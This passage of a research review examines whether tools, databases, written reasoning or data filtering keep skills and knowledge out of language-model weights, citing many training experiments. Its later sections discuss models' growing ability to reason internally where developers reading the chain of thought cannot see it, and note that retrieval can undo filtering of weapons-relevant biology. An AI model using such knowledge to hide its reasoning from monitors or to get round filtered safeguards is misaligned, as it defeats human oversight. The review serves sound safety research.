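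$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(x),$$

where ∇ℓ(*x*) is the document's gradient, ∇*f* is the gradient for the answer, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss. A document has a large influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that also matters for the answer.

The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answer to a mathematical question appeared there in 7.4% of cases for the smaller model and never for the larger. The influential documents for mathematical questions mostly showed how to do the same kind of problem with other numbers. For each of the larger model's 20 slope questions, at least one of the 100 most influential documents explained the method or implemented it in code, and one of these documents was a JavaScript function. Documents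 that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, which was not true of most factual questions.

Even if every sum in ordinary prose had a calculator attached, the JavaScript function would not have one, and the model would still learn something from that function about calculating any slope.

These are estimates, however, and Ruis and colleagues didn't retrain the models without the documents. They did check the method on a smaller fine-tuning set, where removing the most influential documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method by retraining. Over a whole training run, the method's scores barely predicted the effect of removing data (a rank correlation of about 0.2). Over short stretches of training they predicted it well, but only the patterns for whole types of text carried over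 to a new run, not the rankings of individual pieces. Ruis and colleagues' conclusion about which kinds of document teach a skill is therefore safer than any claim about a particular document.

### When a threshold would change the result

The power law assumes that each extra example helps a little. If a model needs a minimum share of examples before it learns anything, high coverage could work much better than the table suggests.

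Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found such thresholds. They mixed 320,000 biographies of invented people into web text and trained models on the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter or less of the text, and began to learn them steadily above 30%. More training hardly helped. At a 20% share, the model had learned almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. A similar jump occurred when they replaced the biographies with exercises in calculating slopes, so thresholds aren't limited to learning facts.

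Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. A well-trained model uses its capacity where it lowers the total loss most, and may use none on a rare subject. This could help offloading, because a calculator removes most of the loss on the sums it covers. Learning to multiply then helps only on the sums it doesn't cover. If those are rare enough, the model may not learn to multiply at all.

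But the threshold falls as models grow. In a simplified version of the argument, the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as $M^{-0.34}$, so the benefit of a little extra capacity for web text falls as $M^{-1.34}$. In a model ten times larger, this benefit is about 22 times smaller, so a skill needs only about 1/22 as large a share to be worth learning. Developers might be able to rely on a threshold in a small model, but it would be a poor safeguard in a large one.

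### Parts that other tasks train

A model may need few unaided examples of multiplication, or none of a particular kind, if it has learned the parts elsewhere. Arora and Goyal try to explain why skills tend to improve together. They treat each passage of text as requiring *k* skills drawn at random from a long list. A passage about a restaurant bill, for instance, might require multiplication, knowledge of how tips work and the ability to tell who "they" refers to. If the model misunderstands a passage, that counts as a failure at all *k* skills.

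As the overall loss falls, the model misunderstands fewer passages. Since passages combine skills at random, the remaining failures can't leave many skills with high failure rates. If the model fails on 10% of passages and each passage requires eight skills, the basic theorem guarantees that at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of at most about 31%.

The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. If the avoidable part of the loss halves, the theory guarantees the same competence at pairs of skills that it previously guaranteed at single skills. Under the Chinchilla formula, halving it takes roughly a tenfold increase in scale. A list of 10,000 skills contains over 400 trillion groups of four, so a model that can handle even a tenth of these groups must have learned most of them without seeing an example.

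However, the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular skill. Multiplication could be among the other 20%, and a calculator makes this more likely by removing failures that would otherwise push the model to learn it. Arora and Goyal also assume the scaling formula and the random mixing instead of deriving them from gradient descent. Their theory makes it plausible that skills spread to new combinations, but it doesn't rule out offloading.

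Lee and colleagues' main experiment gives direct evidence that a model can learn to combine operations in an order missing from its training data. They trained small models from random weights on half web text and half arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that multiplied first and then added, but none that added first and then multiplied. The larger model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200 test problems of the missing kind, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none. A calculator that covered only the add-then-multiply problems would therefore probably not have kept that skill out of the weights.

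In ordinary pretraining, combinations also tend to appear after their parts. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested saved versions of nine language models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 tasks. They made 38 of the tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. The chained tasks mostly emerged after their components, and the order was similar in models trained on quite different text, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Models would learn easy tasks before hard ones anyway, so the order alone doesn't prove that the parts helped. Having the parts also wasn't always enough, since scores on chains that included spelling a word backwards usually stayed at zero throughout training.

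A model may also learn the parts of a skill in pretraining and combine them later. In an experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models learned functions *f* and *g* separately but never *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning could then teach them the combination. A withdrawal test straight after pretraining would have missed this skill, which the models were about to learn in the next stage of training.

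### How few examples it takes

The number zero is a good test of near-complete coverage. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained models on 10,000 short sums with the digits 1 to 9, then tested them on sums that contained a zero. Models of GPT-2's size never learned to handle zero from the other digits, and two existing models with a billion parameters did no better. (The models had seen the symbol, but only at the end of answers such as 10.)

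The researchers then put a few sums with zero into the training set. With 64 of them, a model pretrained on ordinary English got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. If all the sums had been generated at random, more than a quarter would have contained a zero, so leaving in 64 is comparable to covering about 98% of the sums with zero. The model still got most of the test sums right at that level of coverage, although complete coverage had kept it from learning to handle zero.

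Pretraining on English reduced the number of examples needed by 48.5% on average. Zeng and colleagues had first removed digits and mathematical symbols from the English text, but they kept number words and common dates. The model may have learned something about numbers from these, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from them or from language in general.

The models also learned to handle some withheld digits without any examples of them. When the researchers withheld a digit other than zero, the models did best with digits in the middle of the range and worst with those near the ends. A model that has learned about 4 and 6 can apparently treat 5 as something in between. Withholding one piece from the middle of a familiar subject may therefore be less effective than withholding one at its edge.

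Even text without meaning can train useful parts of a model. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets. The models then learned to find one item among 30 labelled ones with 98% accuracy, compared with 10% for models that started from random weights. Patterns from a simple cellular automaton, in which a row of ones and zeros changes by a fixed rule, helped models learn a form of addition. These models still needed examples of addition, but fewer of them. Shuffling the training sequences removed the benefit. A small amount of such data also sped up ordinary pretraining in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. One set of models needed only 67% as much code to reach the same loss.

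### Transfer is uneven

Code and mathematics seem similar enough that learning one should help with the other. Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave each the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports experiments that each left out one pretraining dataset. Code helped mathematics more than mathematics helped code, and leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a broad collection of educational web pages, reduced performance across subjects the most.

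Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, got the opposite result for code at a much larger scale. With 10 trillion tokens of training text, models that trained on code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics than models that didn't. Adding mathematics raised scores by 37.11% on CodeForces, a programming contest test, but lowered them by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what a program does.

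Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as code. Zhao, Fang and colleagues removed comments and explanations from their code, but both versions of their training text kept pages that mix code with prose. They also held the total amount of text fixed, so code displaced other material that might have helped more. Replacing some of the ordinary mathematics text with more structured, step-by-step material raised mathematics scores by 17.56%. Text that shows intermediate steps seems to transfer better than code alone.

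The format of the training text also matters. Lee and colleagues took a model that was just beginning to solve the test problems and continued its training without one type of arithmetic text. When they removed worked examples, the model answered no problems correctly, compared with 148 out of 200 when they removed the same amount of text at random. The remaining text still showed the operations in words, in code and as separate facts, so arithmetic may transfer poorly between formats. But only the worked examples used the test's format, so the model may have kept some arithmetic that the test couldn't detect.

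### Rules that no document states

Suppose a developer deletes every explanation of multiplication from a model's training data but leaves the invoices. The model could still work out from the quantities, prices and totals that multiplication connects them. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this kind of inference by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that implied a conclusion without stating it.

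In one task, GPT-3.5 was trained on short pieces of Python code that gave the input and output of functions with meaningless names. The functions included *x* + 14 and division by 3, rounded down. The model was never given their definitions, but it could write correct ones for most of the simple functions. It could also find a function's input from its output, although it had trained only in the other direction.

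In another task, the training text gave distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337", which was really Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so a single distance revealed little about which city it was. When asked to name such places, the fine-tuned models gave the right city 56% of the time, and they could often pick out its typical food as well. They did this without writing out any reasoning and with none of the distances in the prompt.

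The models combined a large amount of evidence. In a task with biased coins, each training example showed individual flips, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers could still tell which of the two coins a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases, using the probabilities the model gave.

The conditions in these experiments favour the objection. The researchers wrote thousands of examples about a few hidden facts, whereas evidence in pretraining text is mixed with everything else. The models also already knew about Paris and simple functions, so they only had to identify something familiar. Results were unreliable for more complicated rules. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous subjects. But their judgement was about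 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so it is little reassurance about the much stronger models of 2026.

Later work has extended these results. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained only to show a behaviour could also describe it. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) examined how well models extend a property from some members of a category to others. Models with more pretraining did this better after learning the same new material. But with the amount of data fixed, larger models did worse, because they tended to recall what they had read instead of generalising from it. If this holds more widely, broad training strengthens inference from scattered evidence, but adding parameters alone does not.

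### Does retrieval help less as a model learns more?

If broad pretraining puts more and more knowledge into the weights, a resource that supplies the same knowledge should become less useful. Singh, Yu and colleagues measured this by training models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the models passages from a searchable collection of text. The amount *G* that this took off the loss on the correct answer roughly followed the formula

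$$G = \frac{C\,\log(1+\eta r)}{m^{\delta}\,(t/10)^{\zeta}}.$$

Here *m* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *t* is the number of training tokens per parameter, and *r* is the size of the collection in billions of tokens. The researchers fitted the other numbers to their results. A positive *δ* means that retrieval helps larger models less, and a positive *ζ* means that it helps less when a model was trained on more tokens per parameter.

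Both numbers were positive on every test except CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, or seven of the nine. On Natural Questions they were 0.60 and 0.26. This means that a model ten times larger, with the same amount of training text per parameter, gained only a quarter as much from retrieval. Ten times as much text per parameter cut the gain by nearly half.

The finding that retrieval matters less as models grow depends on the measure. It holds for the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. But when the measure was which answer the model picked on multiple-choice tests, retrieval generally helped larger and more heavily trained models *more*, probably because they are better at using a passage to choose between answers.

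More importantly for offloading, none of the models had retrieval during training. The researchers added it only afterwards, as in ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, so the study can't show what the weights would have learned if a database had supplied the answers during training.

One of its results even supports offloading. For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving text they had already trained on gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new text. The models had evidently failed to retain much of their training text. So if a database fails to supply a fact once or twice during training, the fact may still never reach the weights in usable form.

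### What a defender of offloading can reply

The evidence on transfer leaves room to defend the offloading argument against this objection. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the model's knowledge of other digits and of English was not enough for it to learn zero. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, each type of pattern helped with some tasks and not others. With related training, a model usually needs fewer examples of a skill, but still needs some. If developers can cover a whole skill and not just some of its uses, the parts it shares with other skills may not be enough for the model to learn the rest.

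There is also some evidence that a resource can weaken learning in broad pretraining. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared models of up to 750 million parameters that were trained on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Performance on later tests improved with longer context up to a point and then declined. The decline could have occurred because the extra context supplied information that the weights would otherwise have had to learn. But the models with the longest context also became worse at predicting text, which a useful resource should make easier. Long contexts may instead have made training harder.

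Another reply is that a weak skill may be harmless. In the coverage calculation, an ordinary model that gets 2% of multiplications wrong would get 8% wrong with 99% coverage. These errors accumulate over a long task. If a plan needs 50 correct steps in a row and the errors are independent, the ordinary model succeeds 36% of the time and the model with 99% coverage succeeds 1.5% of the time. For a skill that matters only in long chains, a fourfold increase in error could provide most of the protection a developer needs.

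This reply is weaker if the model can check its work, because then it doesn't have to get every step right the first time. A partly learned skill is also a good starting point for further training. Zeng and colleagues needed only a few dozen examples to get from failure to a usable grasp of zero. Because the calculation multiplies the ordinary model's error, offloading harms the skill least in models that would otherwise have been best at it.

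### Why facts and general skills fare differently

The gradient-pressure argument is strongest for rare facts, because how much a model learns depends on the number of examples it must predict unaided, not on their proportion. Suppose the training text mentions someone's birthplace 50 times and a database covers 99% of the mentions. If the gaps are random, there is a 61% chance that the model never has to predict the birthplace unaided. With the same coverage, a skill that comes up 10 million times still has 100,000 unaided examples.

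Those examples also teach the model more when they belong to a skill. An uncovered multiplication teaches it something about all the others, as Ruis and colleagues' slope questions illustrate, while an uncovered mention of a birthplace teaches it about one person. Most facts have few parts that other text could train, and a model has little else to infer them from. This fits the results for Co-LMLM, where training on broader text didn't stop the database from keeping facts out of the model's weights.

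The difference between facts and skills is one of degree. A very famous fact comes up as often as many skills do, and the City 50337 experiment shows that a model can infer an unstated fact when enough other information depends on it. A general skill could be easier to offload if it is rare and appears in a recognisable form. For a common skill such as arithmetic, developers would have to find nearly all of its uses, including those in code and proofs, whether they supply the answers, filter the text or route its gradients elsewhere.

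## Do models trained with tools or written reasoning lose the unaided skill?

Developers usually give a model tools after pretraining, too late to prevent a skill such as multiplication from forming. A calculator might still stop the skill from improving, or the skill might decay from disuse as the model comes to rely on the tool.

### How reinforcement learning with tools works

In this kind of training, the model can call a tool while it works through a problem, for example by sending it a few lines of Python code. The reward is typically 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

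Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, or a close variant of it. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt *i* gets a score called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

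The argument for offloading has a reinforcement-learning form. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a multiplication problem. In six it uses the calculator and gets the right answer, and in two it multiplies unaided and gets it wrong. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.58, and each wrong one −1.73. Training therefore pushes the model towards the calculator and away from multiplying unaided, without teaching it how to multiply. If all eight attempts use the calculator and succeed, no reward differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

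But the reward applies to the whole attempt, so rewarding a successful one also strengthens the model's ability to understand the question, plan the steps and use the result. Unaided accuracy can therefore rise during tool training if it depends on the same abilities.

As with the databases, a drop in accuracy when the tool is removed shows only that the model relies on it. To find out whether training damaged the skill, experimenters have to compare the model's unaided accuracy before and after training. They also need to compare it with a copy trained on the same problems without the tool, to find out whether the skill would have improved more that way.

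### Signs that the unaided skill suffers

The largest drop comes from a small student experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model. The task was Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. The students fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 solutions by a larger model that often used a calculator, then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One copy had a calculator throughout and another never had one. When tested without a calculator, the copy trained with one succeeded in 3.6% of attempts and the other in 36.8%.

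Much of this drop came from habit. About two-thirds of the calculator-trained copy's attempts still tried to call the missing calculator, and one did so 135 times. But habit may not explain the whole drop, because even if all the successes came from the remaining third of attempts, only about 11% of those would have succeeded.

The drop also depended on the model's starting solutions. When these rarely called the calculator, the calculator-trained copy scored 57.9% without it, compared with 55.1% for the copy that had never had one. The calculator-trained copy hardly used the calculator even when it was available, so it had little to offload. Each figure comes from one training run and 50 puzzles.

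The students cite *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) for the claim that a model's capability collapses once the tool is gone, but the paper's main result is about how often models call tools. During reinforcement learning with a Python interpreter, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students.

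A model can call a tool constantly and still have the skill. Zeng, You and colleagues had several models answer each problem 1,024 times without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls per problem even on those it solved unaided more than 90% of the time. They explain this with a simple condition. If a right answer is worth *R* and each unit of cost *C* counts for *λ*, calling the tool pays when

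$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{no tool}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\big(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{no tool}}\big).$$

When the reward depends only on correctness, *λ* is zero, so any improvement in the chance of a right answer justifies a call. Adding a penalty of 0.05 per call cut the 7-billion-parameter model's calls from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, while its average accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

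An appendix to the paper has more direct evidence on unaided skill. It reports how many problems each model solved without tools in at least half of its attempts. The tool-trained models appear to be built on the Qwen models listed above them.

| Model | School problems solved (of 1,319) | AIME problems solved (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,234 | 9 |
| 7B after tool training | 1,195 | 1 |
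| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,274 | 11 |
| 32B after tool training | 1,270 | 10 |

The smaller model seems to have lost most of its already limited ability on the competition problems, while the larger one lost almost none. Zeng, You and colleagues call this only a potential decline, which is fair given that there were just 60 problems. The tool training also began with fine-tuning on worked solutions that used tools, and that stage alone could have caused the loss.

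Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, tried to prevent such losses. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and penalised tool calls, but only in correct attempts at problems the model could already solve fairly often. On school problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's tool calls fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, while its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. With tools disabled, the method scored 4.8 points higher on the 2024 AIME than ordinary tool training. Ordinary tool training therefore left the unaided score lower than it could have been. But the test disabled tools by refusing the model's calls, so some of the 4.8 points may come from attempting fewer calls rather than from better mathematics.

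### Signs that it keeps improving

Studies of models that process images mostly suggest the opposite. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to answer questions about small details in large pictures, with a tool that let them crop the picture and zoom in. Qwen3-VL-8B had trained with this tool before its release, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not.

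The researchers tested saved versions of each model on six benchmarks, with and without the tool. They split the change in accuracy since the start of training into two parts:

$$f_{\text{with}}(t) = f_{\text{without}}(t) + \Delta_{\text{tool}}(t).$$

Here $f_{\text{with}}$ is the change in accuracy with the tool, $f_{\text{without}}$ is the change without it, and $\Delta_{\text{tool}}$ is the growth in the gap between the two accuracies. Summed over training, ignoring signs, the tool's part made up 30% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. More than 70% of the change was in unaided accuracy. For Qwen3-VL the tool's part was negative, because unaided accuracy rose faster than accuracy with the tool.

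Ma and colleagues also trained copies of the models without the tool, a comparison needed to tell whether the tool held the models back. Training with the tool made almost no difference to the unaided skill. Tested unaided, Qwen2.5-VL ended at 63.6% when trained with the tool and 64.4% when trained without it, and Qwen3-VL ended at 68.1% and 67.8%. Throughout training, the two copies of each model differed by less than 2 points on average.

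The gradient-pressure argument doesn't clearly predict a loss of the unaided skill here, because zooming in doesn't give the model the answer. The model still has to decide where to look and recognise what it sees, which is most of the skill. It often failed at one or the other, which left many errors to learn from. Of 99 examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after zooming, it had zoomed in on the wrong place in 52. In another 37, the enlarged picture contained the answer but the model missed it.

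A withdrawal test that describes the tool in the prompt but forbids its use can make a model look much more dependent on the tool than it is. In the same study, prompts of this kind lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL, compared with prompts that didn't mention the tool.

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports a similar rise for DeepEyes, another model trained to zoom. Its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on V\*, a test of finding small objects, and from 69.3% to 73.5% on HR-Bench 4K, a test with high-resolution pictures. The model called the tool frequently throughout, but its unaided skill did not decay from disuse.

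### When a model stops using its tool

Sometimes a model stops using a tool on its own. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) took Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already zoom, and trained it on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional scenes, such as which of two objects a person is facing. They tested it on the 5,250 questions of 3DSRBench.

| Training | Attempts using the tool at the end | Accuracy (%) |
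|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 59.2 |
| Tool banned throughout | 0% | 58.1 |
| Bonus for using the tool | 100% | 59.9 |
| Reward for varied attempts | 3% | 62.9 |
| Reward for varied attempts, tool banned | 0% | 57.8 |

At the start of ordinary training, the model used the zoom tool in about 20% of its attempts. By the end it had nearly stopped using it, although its accuracy had risen from 54.5% to 59.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool works as scaffolding, which helps the model learn early on and can then be removed. The 1.1-point difference between ordinary training and training with the tool banned is weak evidence for this, since another training run might have reversed it. The 5.1-point difference between the two runs that rewarded variety is more convincing. With the tool, varied attempts meant looking at more parts of the picture, and the model seems to have kept what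 it learned.

The model that received a bonus for zooming is the most likely to have offloaded some skill. Its score of 59.9% can't show whether it did, because it zoomed in every attempt.

The mathematics and image studies seem to conflict, since the mathematics model used its tool increasingly often and the image model stopped using its tool. The condition from *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* can account for both results. Running Python code greatly improves a small model's chances on a competition problem, so training favours calls. Zooming in barely helps with questions about the layout of a whole scene and makes the attempt longer, so even a slight disadvantage is enough for training to eliminate it.

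### Teaching the tool's job to the model

Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, tried to move tools' abilities into a model's weights, the opposite of offloading. Their tools read text in pictures, turned charts into tables and located objects. They first measured how much of the tools' abilities a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model picks up from ordinary tool training.

They took questions that the starting model got wrong but answered correctly when given the tool's output. After training, they measured the share of these questions that the tool-trained copy could answer unaided and a copy trained without tools still couldn't. This internalisation rate peaked at about 0.19 and then fell to 0.14. The benefit of having the tools available also fell, from a peak of 6.4 points to 3.6.

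The rate counts only questions where the tool-trained copy did better. Two equally good models would disagree on some questions by chance, and if each solved a random half, the rate would be 0.25. A rate of 0.14 therefore doesn't show that tool training produced a better unaided model overall, and it is compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding that the two models were nearly equal.

Comparisons between kinds of question are more informative. Image models shrink large pictures before processing them, which can erase small print that a tool working on the original can still read. Cui and colleagues identified such cases by running the tools on the shrunken pictures. The model could learn to do the tools' job when the tools still found the evidence, but the internalisation rate stayed near 0.02 when they didn't. Giving the model sharper versions of those pictures made the questions almost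 as learnable as the rest. A model can't learn a tool's skill if its own input lacks the information the tool uses, so such a tool is a good candidate for offloading.

The researchers then withdrew the tools by steadily reducing each request's chance of success from 100% to zero over the first 500 of 600 training steps. When a request was refused, the model had to write down what it thought the tool would have returned. The real tool still ran, but the model couldn't see the output and was rewarded for matching it. Training also pushed the model's reasoning towards what it would have written with the real output in its context.

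| Training | Internalisation rate | Average score without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual withdrawal with all the teaching signals | 0.42 | 74.3 |
| Tools removed all at once, at step 250 | 0.27 | 72.5 |
| Gradual withdrawal without the two signals above | 0.16 | 72.1 |
| A cost for each tool call | 0.13 | 71.9 |
| No tools | – | 70.8 |

Withdrawal alone did little. Without the reward for matching and the push on the model's reasoning, the rate was only 0.16, close to the 0.14 of ordinary tool training. Training the model directly on the tool's output made the difference, and loss masking prevents that training. A developer who wants a skill to stay outside the weights should therefore keep masking the tool's replies.

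The student experiment with Countdown fits this. The students made the calculator gradually less available to a third copy of the model and removed it for the last third of training. This copy succeeded in 36.8% of its unaided attempts, the same as the copy that had never had a calculator. When the students gave both copies a calculator, the two scored 48.8% and 48.4%. Gradual withdrawal prevented the collapse, but the resulting model performed about the same as one trained without the tool.

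Models seem to absorb written guidance more easily than tools. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes training coding agents with instructions on how to approach a repair and a set of tools that changed as the agent learned. The gains from the instructions persisted after the researchers removed the instructions, but removing the tools and the scripts that ran alongside them lowered scores by up to 7.7 points. In reinforcement learning, instructions help the model produce successful attempts, and training then makes those attempts more likely. The result is still a little surprising, because a prompt that elicits a trait during fine-tuning can leave less of the trait in the weights.

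### Does size, task or prior skill explain the disagreement?

Larger models probably lose somewhat less of the unaided skill. The worst collapse was in a model with half a billion parameters, and the unaided AIME score fell in the 7-billion-parameter model but hardly at all in the 32-billion-parameter one. *SpatialCLI* (2026) reports on three sizes of a model that first learned to use tools for spatial questions and then learned to answer without them. The three scored within a point of each other with tools, but both larger versions did substantially better than the 8-billion-parameter one without them.

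But model size can't be the whole explanation. The half-billion-parameter model kept its skill when its training started from solutions with few calculator calls. The image models were about the same size as the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and their unaided accuracy rose.

What a model learned before tool training also affects whether it loses the unaided skill, and a strong habit of calling the tool seems to be a greater risk than a weak skill. In the Countdown experiment, changing only the starting solutions determined whether a collapse occurred. But familiarity with a tool is not enough to cause harm. Qwen3-VL could already zoom, and its unaided skill improved as much as that of the copy trained without the tool.

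Whether the unaided skill declines depends mostly on the kind of tool. A calculator or Python interpreter can replace a skill completely because the model only has to copy the result, whereas a zoomed picture still needs interpreting. Unaided performance dropped only in cases involving calculation, and the clearest gains all involved images. The gradient-pressure argument predicts this pattern, because training puts pressure on a skill only where the tool leaves errors.

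This explanation is tentative, because none of these experiments gave the same model both kinds of tool. A good test would be to train two copies of a large model on arithmetic problems, one with a calculator and one without, and compare their unaided scores on prompts that don't mention the calculator. If the calculator-trained copy did worse, a relearning test could help show whether the skill was lost or only hidden.

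An ability that a model doesn't practise can fade during reinforcement learning. In the *SpatialCLI* experiments, a model that trained without its tools began to lose its ability to use them after about 100 steps. A model that always uses a calculator could similarly lose its ability to multiply unaided, though further training might restore it.

### Written reasoning as a parallel

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To multiply 37 by 48, a model might write that 37 × 50 is 1,850, that 37 × 2 is 74, and that the difference is 1,776. Once these steps are in its context, the final answer is easy to predict, so training puts little pressure on the model to work out the whole product internally.

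Unlike a calculator's output, each step of written reasoning comes from the model's own weights, and training improves the model's ability to write it. Written reasoning can therefore offload only the ability to do several steps at once without writing them down. Whether models retain that ability matters for safety, because developers read the written reasoning to catch dangerous plans and can't read what a model works out internally.

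*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, measured this ability in 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other subjects. Prompts and output restrictions kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

For each question, the researchers found or estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some times came from existing data and small trials, and a Claude model estimated the rest. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

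$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}.$$

Here *t* is the human time, *b* sets how steeply success falls on longer questions, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the value of *t* at which it answers correctly half the time. GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes.

The horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Measuring difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve a question gave a similar doubling time of 437 days. GPT-5.5's horizon by this second measure was about 1,500 tokens. If the trend continues, models released since GPT-5.5 should already be somewhat beyond three minutes, and the horizon will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

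These figures probably underestimate what the models can do. A model trained to reason in writing may do badly when it has to answer immediately, just as the image models did when they could see a tool but not use it. However, some of the benchmarks test factual recall, which requires no reasoning.

The trend rules out the strong claim that written reasoning has wiped out models' ability to answer without it, since that ability kept improving while developers trained models to write out more and more reasoning. But without a comparison group, the trend can't show whether written reasoning slowed the improvement, sped it up or made no difference. Newer models are also larger and trained on more and better text, and any of these changes could have raised the horizon while written reasoning held it back.

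Even a sizable effect would be hard to detect. Suppose written reasoning had lengthened the doubling time from 300 days to 373 over the last two years. Without that slowdown, the horizon would now be about four minutes instead of three. Both doubling times lie well within the confidence interval.

Ward and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the horizon for software tasks doubles every 182 days when models can write out their reasoning, about twice as fast as the unaided horizon. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and the researchers conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. Offloading could explain this if written reasoning relieved the pressure to work things out internally, but the same pattern could also appear if longer written reasoning were simply an easier way to improve results and had no effect on the unaided skill. The two rates are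 also hard to compare because they were measured on different tasks.

Separating these explanations would require training two copies of one pretrained model on the same problems, one writing out its reasoning and the other required to answer immediately, and then testing both without written steps. Ma and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the zoom tool, and without it their rising curves would have been just as ambiguous.

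## Can the pressure be removed across a whole training corpus?

The objection from broad pretraining depends on text where the model needs a skill and has no help. A defender of offloading could respond by changing the whole corpus, either deleting such text or supplying help wherever the skill comes up. Co-LMLM supplied help for facts by annotating all of Wikipedia. Some researchers have deleted the text on whole subjects, such as virology. Others have kept it but confined what the model learns from it to a part of the network that they can remove later.

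### Deleting the text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 relevant documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. The strictest version of the filter deleted everything it flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

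When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance, which suggests that broad pretraining hadn't rebuilt this knowledge from the other 92%. Their scores in unrelated subjects didn't suffer. They were also slow to relearn the material, resisting fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. But the questions ask for specific facts about pathogens and laboratory methods, which a model can't easily infer from other text.

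When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well, so a search tool could undo much of the protection. The researchers point out that a company could also make use of this by connecting the model to a restricted database only for trusted users. That would be a form of offloading, but the filter, not the database, would keep the knowledge out of the weights.

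Rathi and Radford compared deleting whole medical documents with blanking out individual medical tokens. When they deleted documents, their 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. When they blanked out tokens, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Blanking out tokens probably had a larger effect because deleting medical documents leaves in all the medical sentences that appear in articles about other subjects. Both methods became more effective as models grew, from 61 million parameters upwards.

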